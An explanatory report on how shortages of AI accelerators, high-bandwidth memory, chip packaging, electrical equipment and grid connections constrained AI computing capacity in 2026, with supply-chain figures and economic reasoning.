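# How shortages of chips and data-centre capacity limit the use of AI

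## What computing capacity is and what it means for it to run short

In the AI industry, computing capacity means accelerators that are installed, powered and connected, so that they can run a model now. It excludes chips that have not been installed and finished buildings without electricity. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Every chatbot answer and every line of code from a coding agent uses accelerator time, so the supply of working accelerators limits how much AI people can use.

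During 2026 the largest owners of these machines repeatedly said that they had too few. In March S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) described demand for AI capacity as exceeding supply at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft. All three are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres worldwide and rent out much of the computing. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that spring that "we are compute constrained in the near term", as quoted in NBR's *AI hyperscalers' architecture of scarcity*. When Microsoft (2026) reported its results in July, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that customers still wanted more than the company could supply. Sellers have a motive to say they are sold out, however. To outsiders, a lack of capacity also looks much like high prices or slow adoption by customers, so the terms need some care before weighing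 the evidence.

### From a question to an accelerator

When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the text travels over the internet to a data centre, a building full of servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. A server built around an ordinary central processing unit (CPU) receives the request and splits the text into tokens, chunks that range from a single character to a whole word. Providers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens. The tokens then go to a server with several accelerators, where the model is already loaded. The model consists of billions of numbers stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory right beside the processor that supplies data fast enough for the processor to use.

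To write one token of the summary, the accelerator reads a large share of those numbers, combines them with the tokens of the contract, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats, so a summary of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 cycles. Reading from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so operators have each accelerator work on many people's requests at once, using one pass through the numbers for all of them. But each open request also needs some memory of its own. A machine can therefore run out of memory for more requests while its processor still has unused capacity, which is one reason memory matters so much to the supply of AI.

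Running a finished model in this way is called inference. Training, the earlier work of making the model, can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to *What is the AI compute crunch*, a Scientific American interview with Lennart Heim, who researches AI hardware. Many accelerators can do either job, so a company that uses more of them to train its next model has fewer to serve current customers. The need for inference grows with the number of users and how much each one asks for. Heim calculates that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily would need close to 100 times the computing power.

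Agents make heavier use of computing capacity. An agent is a program in which a model plans a task, uses tools, checks the results and continues, so one instruction from a person sets off a long series of requests to the model. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that reasoning, video and agentic tasks use hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query. Charts by Kauf (2026), in a set of IEA slides titled *Key questions on energy and AI*, show less than half a watt-hour for a text query and tens of watt-hours for an agentic one. Agents also use ordinary processors (CPUs) to co-ordinate their steps. The bank Morgan Stanley, cited in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, estimates that agentic systems use one CPU for every GPU, compared with one for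 every twelve in chatbots.

### What a working site needs

Accelerators sit in racks, and the newest racks are hard to house. One is about the size of a large refrigerator and can weigh more than a pick-up truck. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A site also needs networking gear, cooling, transformers to lower the voltage, and either a grid connection or its own generators. The factories that make the processors and memory are further up the supply chain.

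Waits range from months for servers to most of a decade for a power line. Hood describes CPUs and GPUs as having the shorter lead times. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, gives figures for memory and electrical equipment from the IEA's 2026 report. The IEA's 2025 report covers transmission lines.

| Part | Usual lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs and accelerators | Short compared with buildings | Microsoft |
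| High-end memory | 1–2 years | currentclimatedp |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | currentclimatedp |
| New chip factory | 2–3 years | Hindustan Times |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | currentclimatedp |
| New transmission line, advanced economies | 4–8 years | IEA |

Kauf adds grid connections and advanced packaging to the list of bottlenecks and plots them all on a scale marked at two, four and six years. (Advanced packaging is the step that joins processor and HBM in one unit; the version at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, goes by the name CoWoS.)

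The waits overlap, since a developer can order transformers while the walls go up. The opening date depends on the slowest part and whatever has to follow it. Companies secure land and power early because these take longest to get and cost less than chips. They buy chips last because chips cost the most and age fastest. Hood told investors that buying in this order lets Microsoft slow its largest expense if demand weakens. It also means that when chips run short, some developers will already have buildings and power but too few chips to use them.

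### Capacity is the smallest of its inputs

A site can run only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows. Write *C* for the accelerators delivered, *P* for the power the site can draw, *e* for the power one accelerator needs (including its share of cooling and of the rest of the server), and *B* for the number of places in finished buildings. Then

accelerators running = min(*C*, *P*/*e*, *B*).

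The binding constraint on a data centre's computing capacity is the one input that would raise output now if there were more of it. A site with ample floor space and power for 50,000 accelerator chips, but only 30,000 chips, can run 30,000. Doubling its electricity supply would not change that, while 5,000 more chips would let it run 35,000. Chips remain the binding constraint until the site has 50,000. After that the constraint is power, and any new chips would sit unused until the site had more of it.

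The same rule applies to making an accelerator, which requires a processor, a set of HBM stacks and time on a packaging line. The investor newsletter longyield said in May 2026 that more CoWoS packaging does not help while HBM is short, and that more of both does not help where the grid cannot support another data centre.

Chips and power can both go unused when they are in different places. If the first site has 30,000 chips and power for 50,000, and a second has 40,000 chips and power for 20,000, the two together have 70,000 chips and power for 70,000 but can run only 50,000. Companies can ship chips between sites, but contracts, designs and ownership get in the way. So although either chips or electricity may be identified as the limit at each site on a given day, there may be no single answer for the industry as a whole. In spring 2026 Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis said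 that there were too few chips to fill the data centres then being built. That October Microsoft announced that some of the capacity it had arranged to rent from other companies would not arrive until the first half of 2027, and Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* pointed to electricity shortages and local opposition as possible reasons.

The rule is limited because it counts machines without accounting for how much work each one does. Better software or a smaller model can let the same accelerator produce more tokens. Microsoft reported in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of the systems behind its Copilot assistants since the start of the year. A gain that large would let a company serve far more requests without new hardware.

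### What counts as a shortage

Anything that costs money is scarce in the sense that people would take more of it if it were free. Accelerators were scarce in that sense ten years ago and will be ten years from now. A shortage is a narrower condition, in which buyers want more at the going price than sellers can deliver. If *D*(*p*) is the amount that buyers want at price *p*, and *K* is capacity, the shortage is *D*(*p*) − *K* whenever this is positive.

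The definition leaves out cases where high prices or slow adoption limit use. Suppose a market has 100,000 accelerators that rent for $2 an hour, and customers want 130,000 at that price. The shortage is 30,000. If the price rises to $3 and customers then want exactly 100,000, the shortage ends. Some customers have been priced out, but anyone willing to pay $3 gets served. If customers instead want only 70,000 at $2, then 30,000 accelerators stand idle, and more chips would not increase use because slow adoption is what limits it.

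In the market at $3 there is no shortage, but use is still limited to 100,000 accelerators, and customers would use another thousand if the price were slightly lower. Capacity can therefore limit the use of AI even when nobody is queuing for it. A shortage at the current price is good evidence that supply limits use, but the absence of a shortage doesn't show much, because a high price may already have kept some customers out.

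A shortage can last when sellers don't raise prices enough to reduce demand. Heim says that in 2026 AI companies preferred to limit each customer's use rather than raise prices, so that everybody could try the product, though he expects prices to resolve the shortage eventually. Flat monthly subscriptions make the shortage worse because customers pay nothing for one more request, while ten times the use costs the provider about ten times as much. Businesses often rent computing under contracts that run for years, and contracts signed before the shortage keep their old prices.

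Computing capacity can also run short while adoption is slow. In spring 2026 the technology blogger Alderson made a rough estimate of adoption from Anthropic's figure of $2.5 billion in annualised revenue for its coding agent, Claude Code. That is about $200 million a month, or two million users at $100 each, which is around 1% of the 200 to 300 million professional and managerial workers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. He put agent use overall at 1–2%. The price per user is a guess, and at $20 a month the same revenue would mean ten million users, so the share could be several times higher. Even then, most office workers had not started using agents, and Anthropic was already struggling to serve those who had. We can infer little from a low adoption rate about whether capacity is sufficient, because a few heavy users can use up the available capacity.

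### Why supply hardly moves in the short run

Most of the accelerators that will be running three months from now were ordered a year or more ago, for buildings whose construction began even earlier. Higher prices today lead to new factories and power lines, but only after the waits in the table above. TSMC's most advanced factories were already running at full capacity in spring 2026.

Suppliers are also cautious, because an unneeded factory can bankrupt the company that built it, a greater risk than an AI company takes when it orders data-centre capacity it turns out not to need. Heim says that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory and could not keep it about 80% busy, and that makers of gas turbines distrust sudden talk of a boom after a flat decade. Memory makers went through a slump more recently, in 2023, when SK Hynix, one of the three large producers, had an operating loss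 of 7.73 trillion won, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*.

Unused accelerator time also can't be stored for later. Demand for inference peaks when people are awake, so a provider may be short of capacity every afternoon and have some to spare every night. Alderson suspected that this was true of Anthropic, though he thought training probably used the spare capacity.

Companies can still increase supply somewhat by installing new chips faster and getting more out of the machines they own. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft cut the time between a GPU arriving at its largest sites and going into service by nearly half. Getting more out of existing machines mattered most in the following quarter, when, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Microsoft (Q1 Results)*, engineers freed up capacity in the existing fleet and sales beat expectations even though some new capacity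 was late.

When supply is nearly fixed, one more accelerator is worth what it would bring in from the most valuable use that now lacks capacity. Economists call this the shadow price of capacity, and it can be well above both the rental price and the cost of the chip. Suppose a company could give an extra hour of computing to a cloud customer who pays $3, to its own assistant, where the hour earns $4, or to a research team whose use of the hour it values at $5. The hour is worth $5, and its value falls to $4 once the researchers have all they can use. If machines stand idle, an extra one is worth nothing for the moment. An extra megawatt is also worth nothing for the moment at a site with power for 50,000 accelerators but chips for only 30,000.

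Large companies face this choice every quarter. When Microsoft (2026) gave its outlook in April, Hood said the company had to weigh Azure, which rents computing to customers, against Microsoft's own applications, its research and the replacement of worn-out servers. Buyers also accept higher component prices partly because an extra unit of capacity is worth so much to them. Microsoft then planned to invest roughly $190 billion in 2026, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices, and Hood still expected the spending to pay off.

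### Four signs that supply limits use

Nobody outside the companies can see how much computing capacity customers would have used if more had been available, but outsiders can look for signs of a shortage. In a shortage, owners should be able to sell new capacity immediately, revenue should rise when capacity is added, old hardware should gain value, and sellers should ration. Each of these signs can also have other causes.

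Quick sales are the easiest sign of a shortage to find. Amazon told investors in spring 2026 that it was earning money on new capacity as fast as it could install it, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers had reserved a significant part of the Trainium4 chips due the next year. But some of the capacity sold may go unused, because buyers who fear going without have reason to reserve early and to reserve too much. TechRadar describes this happening with electricity in Britain, where applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year. According to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in November that several chipmakers might be counting on the same orders from the same few AI companies, even while supply lagged behind current demand.

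Revenue that follows capacity is better evidence, especially when the capacity arrives earlier or later than planned. A company normally builds where it expects customers, so capacity and sales would rise together even if neither caused the other. But whether a delivery is early or late depends on builders and suppliers, and very little on how many people want AI that month. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft got capacity running earlier than planned, and Azure's revenue came in above forecast. The same happened the next quarter, when extra capacity became available and customers took it up quickly. The second result is weaker evidence because Microsoft had begun charging by use for GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, in June, and Hood named that change as another source of the gain.

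In the quarter to September, some rented capacity did not arrive on time. Azure's revenue still grew 48%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, while analysts had expected 44%, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. Efficiency gains had made up for the missing machines. This is consistent with a supply limit, since customers again took whatever capacity became available, but it shows that hardware deliveries alone are a poor measure of capacity. How much more Azure would have sold if the deliveries had been on time is unknown.

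Computer chips normally lose value as better ones come out, but the rent of Nvidia's H100, a GPU launched in 2022, rose by about 30% in roughly the six months to spring 2026. Hindustan Times attributes this to customers who could not get newer models, and such a rise would be unlikely if many machines were idle. Other factors can also raise rents. Existing chips become more valuable when replacements cost more, and contract prices for ordinary memory nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Better software can make an old chip more useful. Where long contracts tie up most of the machines, the quoted rent may come from a thin market in which a few anxious buyers move the price.

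Providers short of capacity may also ration it. In late March some of the heaviest users of Claude, Anthropic's model, used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes after the company made sessions at busy hours count more towards the limit. On April 20th GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its programming assistant. A limit on a flat-rate plan is weak evidence of a shortage by itself, because a provider with plenty of machines would still need one to keep a few customers from costing far more than they pay. Limits may also push people towards more expensive plans, and faulty software can cause outages. Limits that tighten only at peak hours are stronger evidence, as is a seller turning away new customers.

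The rival explanations account for different signs. Over-ordering can fill order books and raise rents, but it brings in no revenue from customers who pay only for what they run. A change in billing can raise revenue without any new machines, but it gives a company no reason to turn away subscribers. In the spring of 2026 all four signs appeared within a few months of each other, and a lack of capacity explains the combination far more easily than several separate causes do. The signs don't show how large the unmet demand was, because a seller that is 2% short and one that is 50% short would both sell every new machine on the day it starts up.

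### The shortage of 2023

The industry had been through a similar shortage three years earlier. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, demand for the GPUs that train and run large models exceeded production within months. "We're so short on GPUs, the less people that use the tool, the better," Altman told the US Senate in May 2023, in testimony that CNN reported that summer. Microsoft's annual report listed the availability of GPUs as a risk to investors for the first time. GPU makers were most constrained by a shortage of silicon interposers, which connect the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Some industry experts thought the shortage could take two to three years to ease, as more factories opened and Nvidia's competitors caught up.

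The shortage of 2026 is broader. Packaging is still a bottleneck, but memory, CPUs, transformers, turbines and grid connections are now bottlenecks too, so fixing any one of them helps less than it would have in 2023. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to stay short until at least the end of 2027. Demand has also changed, as businesses now pay for agents that use tokens over long runs of work. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, quadrupled between January and March 2026.

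The shortage has also lasted longer than forecast. *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Microsoft expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. By April 2026 it expected the shortage to last until at least the end of the year. In October, after a year in which Microsoft had added data centres on five continents, demand for Azure still exceeded supply.

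## What limits the output of AI chips

In 2026, memory was the scarcest part of an AI accelerator. In late 2024 the main shortage had been in packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and in a few years it may be in the processors themselves. Very few companies do any of this work. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and packages most of them, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

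Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A factory prints dozens of copies of a processor on it and cuts them apart into dies. A packaging line mounts one or more dies beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and another company builds the finished accelerators into servers. According to *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the supply of AI chips, wafer production ends about ten weeks before an accelerator is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before. A delay in memory deliveries in October therefore reduces the number of accelerators available to sell in December.

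### Processor wafers

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. The industry names each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3nm generation brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 5nm 28% and the new 2nm generation 8%, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report with a transcript of the company's October call. AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026), a newsletter article, reported in July that customers had already taken all the 3nm output for the year.

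TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches the planned level, but it has made an exception for 3nm. It plans to start volume production at a new factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, and at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of that year. Another Tainan factory and one in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers. It expects its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and has nearly 20 factories under construction in total.

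The supply of processors did little to limit the output of accelerators in 2025, because AI used a small share of advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that four accelerator designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 10% of these wafers that year. Apple alone probably used more 3nm wafers than all four together. An accelerator designer that needed more wafers could outbid a maker of phone chips without waiting for a new factory. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI predicts that outbidding other buyers will get harder as Nvidia's newest accelerators, Rubin, move to 3nm and AI takes a larger share of wafers.

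### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a stack of dies of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. SK Hynix has almost half the HBM market, according to figures from the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). But it may already have lost its lead to Samsung, which sold more HBM in the third quarter, according to an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein cited in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

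On October 28th SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), but that includes orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts with 14 large customers, which run for up to five years, cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company has already settled next year's volumes and prices for HBM.

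The company also said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Over-ordering may have inflated that figure, but some customers are also redesigning their products to use less memory. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, they are moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight, which SK Hynix described as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply. They would have no reason to do this if they were only ordering more than they needed.

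Micron has contracts for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 deliveries, according to Fakti.bg. Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), though that figure covers much more than high-bandwidth memory.

SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the company expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company's first factory at Yongin is due to start up in 2027. Even so, SK Hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, though it is negotiating long contracts and benefits if its customers believe this forecast.

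### Packaging and servers

CoWoS packaging connects processors to memory through interposers, and its capacity is measured in wafers of these interposers. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI put it at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. AI Central reported in July that TSMC had sold all its CoWoS capacity through the end of the year and that waits ran into 2027. In October, TSMC still described demand for CoWoS as strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

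The number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting bigger and fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and 14 times as large. Each bigger package holds more computing power.

Other companies can do some of the packaging, including SPIL and Amkor, which both have agreements with Nvidia. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says CoWoS is still customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

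Server assembly seems to limit output the least of the four steps, though the evidence is thin. Nvidia says its largest customers got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, November 2026). Parts are a bigger concern than labour or floor space. Fakti.bg reports that Coherent, which makes the optical components that carry data between machines, has filled nearly all of its 2027 capacity, and that some of its customers are reserving parts for 2028.

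### Which part runs out first

We can roughly estimate how many accelerators these capacities could support in a year by assuming that the whole industry makes only Nvidia's B300, which has two processor dies and 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM in eight stacks. The estimate extends the pace of the fourth quarter of 2025 to a full year, because that is the latest quarter for which Epoch AI estimates both packaging and memory supply.

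The calculation assumes a number of accelerators per packaging wafer and a price for memory. Nvidia sold about 3.8 million accelerators in 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, and used 187,000 packaging wafers, or about one wafer for every 20 accelerators. Nearly all of those accelerators had a single die, so 15 per wafer is a reasonable guess for the larger B300. The calculation needs a memory price because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars. Epoch AI uses $12–15 per gigabyte for an older type of HBM, and the calculation uses $15.

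| | Packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Supply at the pace of Q4 2025 | 66,000 wafers a month | $11.2 billion a quarter |
| Supply per year | 792,000 wafers | $44.8 billion, or 83 million stacks of 36 GB |
| Needed per accelerator | 1/15 of a wafer | 8 stacks |
| Accelerators per year | 11.9 million | 10.4 million |

Memory is the tighter limit, but only slightly. The two limits would be about equal if each wafer yielded 13 accelerators instead of 15, or if memory cost $13 per gigabyte.

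A second comparison avoids both assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 84% of the world's CoWoS capacity and 97% of its HBM in the same quarter. Making 3% more of the same products would have used up the HBM, and making 19% more would have used up the CoWoS capacity.

A year earlier, in the fourth quarter of 2024, packaging was the tighter limit. The four used 98% of packaging capacity but only about two-thirds of the HBM. TSMC then raised its packaging capacity by about 70% in a year, while Nvidia moved to accelerators that need far more memory. The H100 has 80 GB and the B300 has 288 GB.

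Packaging capacity averaged about 85,000 wafers a month in 2026, based on the midpoints of the analysts' ranges. That is enough for about 15 million B300s, which would need 122 million HBM stacks, nearly 50% more than the 83 million in the table. Memory makers do not consistently report HBM separately, so outsiders can't be sure how much output grew. But customers are settling for shorter stacks, which suggests that HBM output has not caught up with packaging.

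### Why suppliers expand slowly

Suppliers have plenty of money to expand. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its third-quarter revenue, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026. In October TSMC raised its forecast for sales growth in 2026 from slightly over 40% to about 44%, but left its investment budget at $60–64 billion. It had spent $40.64 billion of that budget by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

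Hardware makers were already cautious about investing in the spring. Hindustan Times compared five large cloud companies with about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and other hardware. The cloud companies had tripled their planned annual investment since 2024, to more than $750 billion, while the hardware makers had raised theirs by only half, to less than a third of the cloud companies' total. TSMC was investing a third of its sales, down from around half in 2022.

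Chip output is slow to grow partly because a factory takes two to three years to build, which extra money does little to shorten, and the machines inside come from very few companies. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC told investors in October that equipment was in tight supply. New entrants need the same machines. Elon Musk has announced a huge chip factory called Terafab, but it is unlikely to start production before 2028. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory.

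A new factory also adds less memory than it once did. SK Hynix told investors that HBM takes more of a factory's resources to produce than ordinary memory, and that finer circuits no longer increase output as much as they used to. TSMC's factories outside Taiwan cost more to run than those in Taiwan, and the company expects them to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years.

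Past losses have also made memory makers wary of building too much. SK Hynix's record profit came three years after a heavy loss, and it is expanding in stages so that it can stop if demand weakens. It is building the shells of new factories early, but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Its long-term contracts keep prices within an agreed range and include deposits, so a customer that changes its mind bears some of the loss. TSMC has sent its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, to see whether its customers' customers could use the chips.

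Epoch AI reported in May that large customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the lithography machines for them. The offers suggest that these customers expect to lose more from a memory shortage than from taking on the risk that the new lines will sit idle, though they would still have to wait for the lines to be built.

### The price of ordinary memory

Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same factories, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for phone and laptop memory. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM, along with NAND flash, the memory used for storage. AI therefore raises the price of ordinary memory by both reducing its supply and increasing demand for it.

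Memory prices kept rising after their jump in early 2026. Hardwareluxx reported that SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high 20s from the second quarter to the third, and its NAND price by one in the mid-20s. The company's revenue rose by 32% over the same period, so the growth came mostly from higher prices and only a little from selling more memory.

This is raising costs for other industries. TSMC said in October that more expensive components were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets, though its revenue from smartphone chips still rose by 10% in the quarter.

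Nvidia has also absorbed higher costs by keeping the prices it agreed on existing orders, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the following quarter. It plans new prices for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, so the rise in memory prices may reach buyers of accelerators about a year after it started.

### How Nvidia buys ahead

At the end of its first fiscal quarter of 2027, in April 2026, Nvidia had committed to buy $119 billion of components and manufacturing capacity. By July the figure was $279 billion, and by October 25th it was $390 billion, more than three times as much as six months earlier. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory contracts that run for several years. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule:

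| Nvidia's fiscal year | Purchases due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

A commitment like this reserves output before it is made. Suppose a memory maker can produce 100 stacks next year and one customer has signed for 60. Everyone else has to share the other 40, however much they offer. They can pay more for those 40, wait for a new factory or design products that need less memory. Large companies have a further advantage because they can promise purchases years ahead and lend suppliers money, which few start-ups could do. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company might offer prepayments or other help to suppliers that expand.

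Nvidia's share of the HBM market grew quickly even before these commitments. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 46% of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Its purchases nearly tripled to $24 billion, while those of all other buyers combined rose from about $10 billion to $11 billion.

Google, Amazon and AMD together roughly doubled their use of HBM, from less than $4 billion to about $7 billion, so the figures don't quite support the conclusion that Nvidia shut out its rivals. The buyers who lost out were other companies, many of them Chinese, and American export controls explain much of their loss. The effect on Nvidia's rivals may be larger from 2027, when deliveries under the new contracts will be much bigger.

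Advance purchases can also increase supply, because a factory with guaranteed customers is a safer investment. In November Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that capacity will come from new factories and how much would otherwise have gone to other buyers. If demand weakened, Nvidia would still have to deal with its $390 billion of advance purchases.

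### What chips from Google, Amazon and AMD add

Customers who can't get Nvidia's accelerators have substantial alternatives in Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew even more, doubling over the same period, because the newer models are faster.

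Google, AMD and Amazon rely on the same suppliers as Nvidia for their AI chips. TSMC makes the processors and provides the CoWoS packaging, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from the same memory makers. In 2025 Google's TPUs took about 13% of CoWoS capacity and AMD's accelerators nearly 9%. Using scarce memory for a TPU may mean one fewer accelerator for Nvidia, so the world's total hardly changes. The alternatives to Nvidia's chips are also running short. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand is outpacing supply, and Amazon had nearly sold out of Trainium2 by April.

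TPUs, Google's AI chips, can help a little when memory limits chip output. They used 13% of packaging in 2025 but only 8% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, whereas Nvidia used 59% of packaging and 69% of HBM. The same amount of memory is therefore enough for more TPUs than Nvidia accelerators. This advantage is shrinking, since Google's newer TPUs carry more memory. Some models also run better on an accelerator with plenty of memory, so making more accelerators with less memory each isn't always better.

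Chips designed for other factories would bring more relief. Samsung makes inference chips for Groq, and Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung about a custom chip on its 2nm process. But Samsung is also short of capacity. By July it had introduced quotas on some processes, giving priority to existing customers, and orders had filled its 4nm lines through 2027, according to AI Central.

### How fast supply is growing

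Despite these limits, supply is growing fast. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, so an accelerator that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia was first producing the H100 in large numbers, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and a pause between Nvidia's chip generations could explain the apparent slowdown.

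In November Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its total computing power, which had grown 2.6-fold measured in 8-bit operations. Both figures cover the same accelerators, but the agent figure uses the group's new Inference Performance Index. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that this index also takes account of memory and communication between chips.

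The difference matters because memory often limits how fast an accelerator can write text. If a new accelerator does twice as many operations per second as an old one but reads its memory four times as fast, it counts as two old accelerators by operations but can do nearly the work of four on a task limited by memory. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, so the average unit of computing power could run about 80% more agent work than a year earlier.

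The higher rate is therefore the better guide to how many agents the hardware could run, while the lower rate is more relevant to training, which relies more on raw arithmetic. Neither rate measures how much of the hardware is in use, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts accelerators once they are ready to install, including those still waiting for data-centre space or electricity.

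## What limits data-centre space and power

In much of the United States and Europe, preparing a building with power and cooling can take longer than obtaining the accelerators that go into it. Developers may wait years for a grid connection, or build their own gas-fired power stations. Both options had backlogs in 2026, when chips and memory were also in short supply.

### From the power line to the rack

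Electricity reaches a large data centre over high-voltage transmission lines. At a substation beside the site, transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear divides the current between the buildings and cuts off faulty circuits. Inside, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries that keeps the servers running during an outage until backup generators start.

AI sites also need batteries because their power demand changes suddenly. Thousands of accelerators working on one training run start and finish each step together. The IEA's full April 2026 report, on which Kauf's slides are based, describes part of a training site whose load rose from 6 to 30 megawatts (MW) in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine needs about five minutes to reach full output, so batteries and capacitors have to supply the difference. The IEA expects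 data centres to have 20–25 gigawatts (GW) of battery storage by 2030, where 1 GW is 1,000 MW.

To get a grid connection, a developer applies to the grid operator or local utility. Engineers then study whether the lines and power stations can handle the extra load, and which of them would need upgrading. According to the April report, this can take five to ten years in many places. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas. The data centre itself usually takes one or two years to build.

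Electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. One small part can delay a transformer. Suppliers quote three to five years for the bushings in tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage. Hitachi Energy announced a new American factory in September 2025 but does not expect to open it until 2028. Large buyers order before construction starts and pay deposits to keep their place in the queue, which developers with less capital find hard to match.

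Connection queues contain more capacity than developers will build. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026 and 410 GW in April, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of this to be phantom demand from data centres. Many developers apply before they have finance or a customer. Speculative filings slowed after Texas began to require proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000. Until a grid operator removes the weak applications, its engineers have to study them alongside the serious ones, which lengthens the wait for everyone.

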